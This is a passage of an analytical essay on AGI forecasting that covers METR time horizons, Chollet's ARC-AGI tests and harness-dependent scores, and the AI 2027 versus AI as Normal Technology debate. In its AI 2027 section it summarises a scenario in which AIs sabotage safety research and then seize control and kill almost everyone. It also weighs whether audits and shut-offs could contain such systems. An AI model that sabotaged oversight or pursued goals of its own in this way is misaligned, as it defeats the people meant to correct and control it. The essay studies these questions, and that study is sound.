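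Using repeated attempts, Zhao found no clear evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, and some evidence that it rises for the five strongest models in METR's original data. The hazard would rise if early errors made later ones more likely, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes. But the finding could also mean that longer tasks are harder per minute. It relies on assumptions Zhao could not check, and in the newer data it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. To settle the question, researchers would have to stop the same task at several different points and count the failures at each.

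### Whether reasoning and tools count as scaling

The best systems of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in more than size. Developers now also train models by rewarding them for correct answers after long written reasoning, during which a model can notice a mistake and try again. They let models search for information, run programs and test the results. Both changes are evidence against the assumption that errors cannot be repaired.

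Gwern's description of intelligence arguably covers reasoning training, which applies a general learning method to more kinds of experience. In a later note, written after several organisations had built models like GPT-3, Gwern said that "the curves have not bent". But LeCun claimed in a May 2025 interview that developers would not reach human-level AI by *just* scaling up language models. If they also needed a different kind of training, he was right to reject that version of the scaling view, even though he expected to replace language models rather than extend them.

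In a July 2025 essay, "How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI", Marcus argued that tool use supports his view. He said that a model that writes and runs code is a hybrid of the kind he had recommended, because the code manipulates symbols exactly. The Olympiad results only partly support him. The Google DeepMind system that reached the silver standard in 2024 evidently benefited from using a formal language in which a computer could check each proof. But OpenAI's model won gold a year later without tools, which showed that Olympiad mathematics doesn't require a symbolic checker.

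Researchers can also test how much a model can do without written reasoning. The post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's model when it must answer immediately, on a different set of tasks from METR's. The same researchers had earlier expected such horizons to exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. This ability has therefore improved much faster than they expected, which favours the scaling view. However, the test does not separate the effect of size from that of training, because practising written reasoning may also make a model better at answering immediately.

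None of this has changed LeCun's mind. At the RAISE Summit in July 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless" with video and industrial sensors, and that this is why there are still no domestic robots. He made a similar argument about driving after the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has a financial stake in the answer, since his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build world models, although the companies that build language models have far more money at stake. METR's results cannot settle his claim, because its tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

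A capable household robot would be better evidence, but it might not settle the argument. If it combined a language model with a network that learned to predict video, defenders of scaling could credit its success to the language model and LeCun could credit it to the video predictor. Researchers could test these explanations by removing each part in turn and comparing how well the robot worked.

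## Chollet's definition of intelligence and the ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that skill at any particular task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or training the system on enough examples. He designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Larger language models made almost no progress on the puzzles for four years. Newer AI systems then beat three successive versions of the test between December 2024 and September 2026, and people still disagree about whether these results refute Chollet or support him.

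### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet describes a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. When it meets a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could play that game extremely well and still be useless at any other. He thought the neural networks of 2019 were not very different. OpenAI Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

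Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with more valuable tasks counting for more. Priors are what the system knew about the task before it began, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much a good solution differs from the simplest program that would have handled the training examples. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, but one needed four times as much information, it scores a quarter as much. Legg and Hutter's formula has no such denominator, so a program with a stored answer for everything would score as well as one that worked the answers out.

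Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of the shortest programs that perform certain tasks. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate his formula for intelligence exactly. He offered it as a guide for designing tests and as one useful definition among many.

Like LeCun, Chollet thinks human intelligence is specialised. He compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, even though human bodies did not evolve for all of these activities. But the same person would die almost anywhere beyond Earth. He concludes that researchers can measure intelligence only over some range of tasks, and for AI he chose the range of tasks humans can do.

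### A puzzle and a prediction

An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. In one puzzle, the input contains a diagonal line and a red obstacle, and in the output the line continues until it hits the obstacle and rebounds. The test-taker must work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new input by drawing the whole output grid. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The puzzles require only ideas that people may be born with, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret for official scoring.

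Chollet later described a language model as a store of millions of small programs, from which the model retrieves and runs the one that best fits the prompt. This implies that a larger model will do better on new puzzles only if its store covers them. Suppose each puzzle's rule is a sequence of three operations, chosen from 100. There are then a million possible rules, and a model that has memorised 1,000 of them solves 0.1% of new puzzles. A model that has memorised 10,000 solves 1%. If each rule has five operations, there are 10 billion possible rules, and 10,000 memorised ones cover only 0.0001% of them.

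A system that knows the 100 operations and can combine them doesn't need to have seen the rule before, but it may have to try up to a million combinations to solve one three-step puzzle. Chollet's model therefore implied that language models of any size would score near zero unless they could adapt at test time, while working on a puzzle. Systems that could adapt would score much higher but would need a lot of computation. The model also implied that developers could raise scores without this ability by training on so many similar puzzles that few rules remained unfamiliar. Anyone who accepted Gwern's scaling hypothesis would instead have expected a large enough model to learn to combine the operations for itself.

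### The o3 preview

The early results favoured Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop to run the tests. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly trains a neural network on each puzzle it has to solve.

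In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The first run cost about $26 a puzzle and the second about $4,560, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". He speculated that o3 searched among many possible chains of reasoning for one that fitted the examples. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

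Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also expected it to score below 30% on the next version of the test, and thought a smart person would score over 95% without training.

### Whether developers bought the later scores

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. A typical puzzle takes a person five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reported that GPT-4.5 scored 0% and o3 only 1% to 2%. In May 2025 a forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, concluded that AI was not close to AGI and would probably be only somewhat better in two years. Fourteen months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both versions of the test at a negligible cost per puzzle, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

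| Test | Released | Early score | Later score | Time from release to later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | GPT-3, 0% | o3 preview, 87.5% (December 2024) | 61 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3, about 3% | GPT-5.6 Sol, over 90% (July 2026) | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) | Under 6 months |

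Chollet and his colleagues suspect that part of this progress came from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes how a model can invent puzzles in the style of ARC, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions, millions of times over. The Foundation believes that leading models have had this kind of training, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that Gemini's training included ARC data, which had been public for years, but not that it included millions of invented puzzles.

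In September, Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) provided better evidence that training on ARC puzzles can produce a high score without general intelligence. It describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data in a few hours on a single chip. The network solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, compared with 82.8% for the cheaper run of the o3 preview. Its score fell to about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so this approach worked less well on the harder test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

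The cost of a score is some guide to how a system achieved it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of over 1,000. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program that searches for short rules without using a neural network. It solved 13% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at $0.000035 each. But cost per puzzle excludes the cost of training, where a developer would buy skill.

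### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a coloured grid and a few possible actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. A person solves most of the games within minutes. The Foundation says humans can solve 100% of them, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

The score for each level is the ratio of human actions to AI actions, squared, so a system that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July.

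In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for OpenAI's new model, because the testers had run it in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines what it sees, what it remembers between steps and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condensed long conversations to fit in its memory.

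| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also corrected a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score.

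Astra is poor at deciding what to write down. This is still a weakness when judging the intelligence of the model alone, but not when judging the model and its software together. People in ARC Prize's tests kept their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with humans, and the Standard harness the fairer one between companies.

Chollet's definition suggests a way to choose between them. It applies to whole systems and counts everything a system knows about a task at the start as priors. A harness that contains strategies for the games should therefore lower the system's measured intelligence, while one that only provides memory should hardly affect it. The Foundation had tested a harness that contained strategies, built at Duke University by researchers who had seen a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one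 game and left it at 0% on another. Astra's adapter worked on nearly every private game, which suggests that it did not depend on strategies for particular games.

Forecasters who judge whole systems need to predict improvements in harnesses as well as in models, and harnesses can improve quickly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, with no change to the model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a larger gain for Claude Opus 5, from an official 30.16% to 99.95%, but this is a vendor's report about its own product.

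Astra was still expensive. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $18 for each game they attempted and finished.

### Refuted or vindicated

The record seems to count against the view that AI lacks something essential. Each test was supposed to expose a gap between AI and people, and each gap closed faster than the one before. ARC Prize had also expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it solved. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

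Chollet's supporters can answer that the scores rose because developers adopted the kind of method he had said was missing. In his report on o3, he wrote that putting more computation into GPT-4 could not have produced o3's results. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that in March 2026 the latest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they could not adapt at test time. His prediction about models without test-time adaptation was therefore right, and it was risky because developers made their models enormously larger over those years.

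Chollet was less successful at predicting which method would work. In 2019 he thought a solver would probably search through programs in a special-purpose language, with basic knowledge of objects and geometry written in by hand. He acknowledged in 2024 that o3 instead reasoned in ordinary language. Developers had added the missing ability by training language models further rather than replacing them. For a forecast, the fact that further training was enough matters more than whether the ability was missing in 2023. If developers can add an ability within a year or so of a test showing that models lack it, its absence delays AGI very little.

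Chollet has changed his assessment of AI several times as the scores rose. In 2019 he thought no existing machine-learning technique could approach ARC, and in 2024 he said o3 had fixed the fundamental limitation of language models. In April 2026 he and his colleagues thought AI was still far from adapting efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation". After Astra, ARC Prize described a "step-function change" in what leading models could do, but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", explaining that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

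### Moving the goalposts

In 2019, Chollet responded to the accusation that AI sceptics move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds. He argued that people were wrong to treat chess as a test of machine intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, but a chess program may have no such ability. In his view, only learning new skills across a broad range could test intelligence in machines.

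This is a good defence of changing one's mind about chess, but it is weaker for ARC, which Chollet designed to test exactly that kind of learning. He wrote in 2019 that a human-level solver could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations, including tasks that normally require human-level fluid intelligence. But he also called the claim highly speculative and warned that shortcuts might defeat the test. The later tests have a more modest purpose. The Foundation says they measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which it calls "definitionally a moving target".

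In 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This standard is clear, but it is difficult to tell when AI has met it, because such tasks may exist even if nobody has found them. The times in the table suggest that each new test lasts for less time than the one before, but three tests are too few to extrapolate from, especially since the third has a different format and scoring rule from the first two.

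Chollet's definition provides a better reason for caution about Astra. Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs within a game, but not what it learned beforehand. Astra may have learned each game quickly, or it may have practised on thousands of similar ones during training. Keeping the games private rules out memorisation, but not practice on similar games. Outsiders cannot inspect Astra's training data, so they cannot estimate the priors in Chollet's formula. However, a sceptic could use the same argument to dismiss any score.

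### Agreeing in advance what a pass would mean

In June 2024 Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast that to change his mind about language models, he would need to see many cases of a model handling tasks that were truly novel relative to its training data. He added that a high score on ARC would not be enough if developers had trained the model on millions of similar puzzles. He set this condition before the results came in, which few people do, but nobody outside the AI companies could check whether a model had met it.

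A forum post about the interview, *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, identified scaling as the key issue between Chollet and his host, Dwarkesh Patel. The term proved vague when o3's results came out six months later. People who believed in scaling could point out that more computation had raised o3's score from 75.7% to 87.5%, while Chollet could point out that larger models alone had failed. Chollet's own foundation now calls reasoning at test time a "second scaling paradigm", so the term no longer distinguishes the two sides.

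The statements before ARC-AGI-3 were no more precise. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize says it stated at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI had arrived. Both statements can be true, but neither specifies how much a given score should change a forecast.

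Suppose two people had bet in March 2026 on whether an AI would score 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by October. The earlier competitions used 85% as the threshold for the grand prize. Astra fell 22 points short on the Standard harness but passed easily on the Provider Adapter, so the bettors would have had to specify the harness in advance, along with the budget and what developers must disclose about training. To learn anything about AGI from the result, each would also have had to write down how likely AGI was to arrive by some date if an AI passed, and how likely if none did. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. These tests have no scores yet, so both sides could write down their probabilities without being influenced by the results.

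## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

An AI system could pass every test Chollet has devised and still change little outside the laboratory if firms and governments were slow to use it. Two works published in April 2025 gave opposing accounts of how quickly more capable AI would change the world. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) detailed a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and surpasses people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. Two weeks later, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet and predicted that its economic effects would take decades.

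### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI to speed up its own research. The first milestone is automated coding by a "superhuman coder," which Eli Lifland described on Lawfare's podcast as a system that matches the best human programmer while working much faster and more cheaply. Coding is only part of research, so the next milestone is a system that also has research taste, the ability to choose which questions to study and which experiments to run. Such a system can do an AI researcher's whole job, including designing its successor. Each generation then helps build a better one sooner, until AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Lifland said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario takes about a year to get from automated coding to this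 level.

AI 2027 measures the speed-up with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and growth in compute for the rest, so the overall pace rises by less than the multiplier. The last column of the table assumes that compute keeps growing at its usual rate.

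| Date in the scenario | System | Progress multiplier | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 times normal |
| By January 2027 | Latest Agent-1 | 2 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 times |
| Mid-2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 times |

A multiplier describes relative speed, and how much progress a company can make with it depends on how much is left to discover. *AI 2027* gives the example of the cost of training a given model, which it supposes has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have reached the limits of the field in five to ten years, AI would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

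In the story, China steals OpenBrain's leading model in early 2027, and the fear of losing the race discourages the company from slowing down. Its staff then find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research. In one ending, the company carries on, and AIs with goals of their own build a robot economy and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors had tried to write a version in which success didn't depend on a few months being enough, but couldn't make one seem realistic.

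The date came partly from a view of what AI still lacked. When the project began in early 2024, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, so developers mainly needed to train it to keep going over many steps. This view treats current systems as general minds that lack one ability. A pluralist would say "long tasks" covers thousands of different skills, from running a laboratory to settling an insurance claim, and would not expect one kind of training to teach them all.

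AI 2027 treats 2027 as the most likely single year for AI that can do virtually everything people can. The median forecasts were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Thomas Larsen. AI 2027 kept the earlier date partly because moving the story by a year or two would have taken a great deal of rewriting. It also allows that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

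A scenario also can't consist of the most probable event at each step. Lifland pointed out that if a startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always writes down the most likely outcome will never include one. The chance of at least one over three years is 67%. *AI 2027* therefore contains many details that its authors considered improbable, and showing that one of them is unlikely does little to undermine the forecast.

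### Capability, power and people with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts like this one are wrong to start from intelligence. They deny that it is well defined across species or measurable on a single scale, which puts them near the pluralist end of the continuum. But they consider it more important that AI's effects depend on power, the ability to modify one's environment, and that humans owe their power to technology. Modern humans differ little biologically from ancestral ones, yet they can alter the planet's climate. A ranking of species by intelligence would put the two groups at nearly the same point despite this difference in power.

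An AI system can also be capable without being powerful. A program might be able to run a power station better than the engineers do, but it has no control over the station until somebody connects it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They want to prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, with measures such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. *AI 2027* expresses doubt that such controls would contain a superhuman system. It puts more weight on alignment, training AI to have the goals its developers intend.

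Narayanan and Kapoor don't think biology sets a limit on human ability that AI could pass and people could not, because tools raise human ability. They compare AI with people who use AI, and say that AI is not more intelligent than those people in any useful sense.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (Scott Alexander et al., AI Futures Project, 2025) responds by borrowing from a half-serious paper that uses the usual objections to superintelligence to prove that no machine could be larger than a human. Whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person depends on whether one measures length or weight, but a jumbo jet is larger by either measure. The response argues that there is likewise no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but that Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and that AI could one day be that far ahead of us.

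This addresses the objection to comparing intelligence at all, but not the choice to compare AI with a person who also has AI. That choice makes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim very hard to refute. A person who can consult an AI can always copy its answer, so the pair should do as well as the AI alone, apart from the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess the human can hardly do better than defer to the machine, in which case the pair is as strong as the AI but the human adds nothing.

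People's control over AI depends on whether they can tell when it is wrong or working against them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people who have to approve every action tend to start approving them without scrutiny, so they prefer audits and monitoring. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people may still formally approve decisions in 2030, but they depend so heavily on AI that they have little power to refuse.

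### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates four things that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of its use through society, which may require new laws, norms and ways of organising work. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan illustrates the sequence with language models, AI code editors, individuals who build simple apps with them, and extreme personalisation.

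Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. That loop took over two decades because developers could not let unsafe cars drive freely to learn. Much of what a firm's staff know is also not written down, so an AI product may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company.

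Organisations adopt AI even more slowly when mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. To explain such caution, they cite a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the company Epic, that seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had information that was available only after a doctor suspected the disease.

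"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from them only after redesigning their buildings around production lines and changing how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Jobs can also survive when AI does part of them well. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models but employed 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of their profession.

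The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. A doctor can open a chatbot today, even if a hospital may need years to approve a sepsis tool. The project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, citing an American Medical Association survey. Most doctors surveyed used AI, but that included tasks such as transcribing notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Surveys can support either side because "using AI" can mean anything from having it type a letter to letting it choose a treatment.

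### Whether AI can remove the obstacles to its own use

Suppose it normally takes two years to develop a new AI method, three to build good products with it, five for people to learn to use them, and ten for firms and laws to adapt. If AI makes only the first stage ten times as fast, the total falls from 20 years to 18.2. If it makes every stage ten times as fast, the total falls to two. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to the first result. They say that many limits on AI are external, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. They also say that many of the limits should be external, which makes their view a policy recommendation as well as a prediction.

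The AI Futures Project expects something closer to the second result, because sufficiently intelligent systems could work on the obstacles themselves. For example, it concludes that self-driving cars took two decades because AI learned inefficiently from its experience. Teenagers need far less practice at the wheel, as LeCun has also noted, and the project sees no reason why AI should always learn so inefficiently. It also expects AI companies to use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape.

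Greater intelligence would help with some obstacles much more than others. A system that learns from less data needs fewer miles on the road to learn to drive, and fewer months inside a company to learn how it works. It can't make a five-year drug trial's five years pass any faster, although it might predict the result well enough for some regulators to accept a shorter trial. People can lift a ban or grant a missing permit, so AI can remove these obstacles by persuading them. Its ability to persuade therefore matters more to this dispute than it first appears.

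*AI 2027* also needs very little diffusion at the start. The first users are the AI companies, which face light regulation, know the technology well and already use their newest models in research, so slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, does not delay them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that building and deploying powerful AI requires feedback from the real world, so a company could not develop it entirely in the laboratory. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system improves the next.

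In the same newsletter, they explained why they think a middle position is hard to find. Each account is a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and reading of evidence support one another, so anyone who combines parts of both risks contradicting themselves. If their own view is wrong, they expect it to be wrong as a whole. When the *AI 2027* team asks them to describe 2035 or 2045, they decline because they think such scenarios are meaningful only to people who already accept the *AI 2027* worldview.

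*AI as Normal Technology* says that its economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. One middle position is to agree that hospitals, courts and factories will take decades to absorb AI, but still fear that within a few years a company will build a system it can't control. The slow adoption of electric motors isn't evidence against this position, because factories had to be reorganised to benefit from the motors, while a company could build an uncontrollable system without any such reorganisation.

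### What the two groups agree on

Three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* also wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025) with Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Members of both groups had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, much like Yudkowsky and Christiano before them, found none.

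The key term in the article is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Before strong AGI, both groups expect AI to behave like a normal technology. When AI automates one task, people will move to another. When it automates part of AI research, some other part will limit the pace, so research will accelerate but not dramatically. Industries will hand work over to AI gradually as they come to trust it. Both groups also agree that the result will not be normal at all if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade.

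They thought AI might match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if AI in late 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure, but won't accidentally book a flight to London and then claim to have done the job. *AI 2027* expects developers to fix such failures, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer, and expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

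Both groups expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that early 2029 would look much like 2025, though the *AI 2027* group only barely agreed. They expected AI to be at least as important as the internet. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that developers should be open about their safety measures and submit to independent audits. They wanted governments to learn enough about AI to follow its development, and they thought AI's spread through the economy was generally good. Both groups would regard a secret intelligence explosion as dangerous.

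The article gives only one clear observation that would separate the two views. If developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view has failed. The authors said they were still working on measures that would give an earlier answer. According to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This test would come sooner, but people could argue about what "worked" means, as they have long argued about AGI.

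Benchmark scores can hardly show which view is right, because both groups predicted high ones. Suppose that one group gave an 80% chance that AI would beat most benchmarks by 2028, and the other gave 70%. If AI did so, the odds between the two views would shift by a factor of only 1.14. The article even mentioned ARC-AGI-3, months before the test's release, as one that AI might beat. GPT-6 Astra's scores in September 2026 surprised many people but did little to settle the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had already told readers that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to adopt their view, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to abandon it.

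Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and this may be the first of their shared forecasts to fail. The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute it, since a mathematician worked on the proof with Claude. If an AI system made such a discovery alone by 2028, both groups would have been wrong, but the discovery would be stronger evidence against the slower forecast.

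### Persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that evidence about capability could refute. They think there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it has at chess. At many others, including forecasting and persuasion, they argue that chance limits performance and people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

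In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Although these opponents were trained humans, Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this kind of test when they discussed an earlier study in which AI tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They noted that people often donate voluntarily, so success at this task is weak evidence that AI could talk anyone into something dangerous.

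The prediction is therefore still correct as worded, but the reasoning behind it is weaker, because people can't have been close to the limit of persuasion if AI raised nearly three times as much as professionals did. Anyone defending the prediction would have to argue that the limit is much lower when the listener stands to lose. That is plausible but needs separate evidence, which will be hard to collect because an experiment that talked people into seriously harming themselves would be unethical.

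The result also bears on whether AI can remove the obstacles to its own use. An official can approve a data centre or relax a rule without acting against their own interest, so ordinary persuasion, which AI did well at, would be enough. But a donation is a much smaller decision than a change in regulation, and the official has colleagues, lawyers and opponents who may also be using AI.

For forecasting, the idea of a limit has a precise form. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gives and what happens, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

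p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error, which remains however good the forecaster is. Suppose p is 80% and a team of experts says 70%. Their expected score is 0.17, and a perfect forecaster's is 0.16, which is only 6% lower. It would take about 250 independent questions of this kind to distinguish this lead clearly from luck. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of situation in mind.

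But the true probability depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose three quarters of the events that looked 80% likely really have a 95% chance of happening, and the rest have a 35% chance. Someone who can tell them apart has an expected Brier score of 0.09, over 40% below the apparent limit. The AI Futures Project made a similar point using history. In 1980 people might have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, but researchers later found superforecasters who did better, and then ways of combining forecasts that did better still. They added that human brains evolved on the savannah, where evolution did not select for the best possible Brier score.

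Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this missed their point. They never meant that the limit was biological, and they agree that better data and training lower the irreducible error. They claim only that a trained team with fairly simple tools can extract almost everything the data contain, because forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from enormous amounts of calculation. But they may underrate how much a machine's speed would help if telling the two kinds of event apart requires reading thousands of local news reports in a dozen languages.

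The prediction concerns trained people, preferably in teams and with tools of their own, so an AI that beats the average entrant in a forecasting tournament would not refute it. To test the prediction, the organisers would have to stop the team from consulting the competing AI, since otherwise the two would give much the same answers. Both sides of the debate would also have to agree beforehand on how large a lead is "meaningful", which Narayanan and Kapoor did not specify.

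### Pace and adoption since 2025

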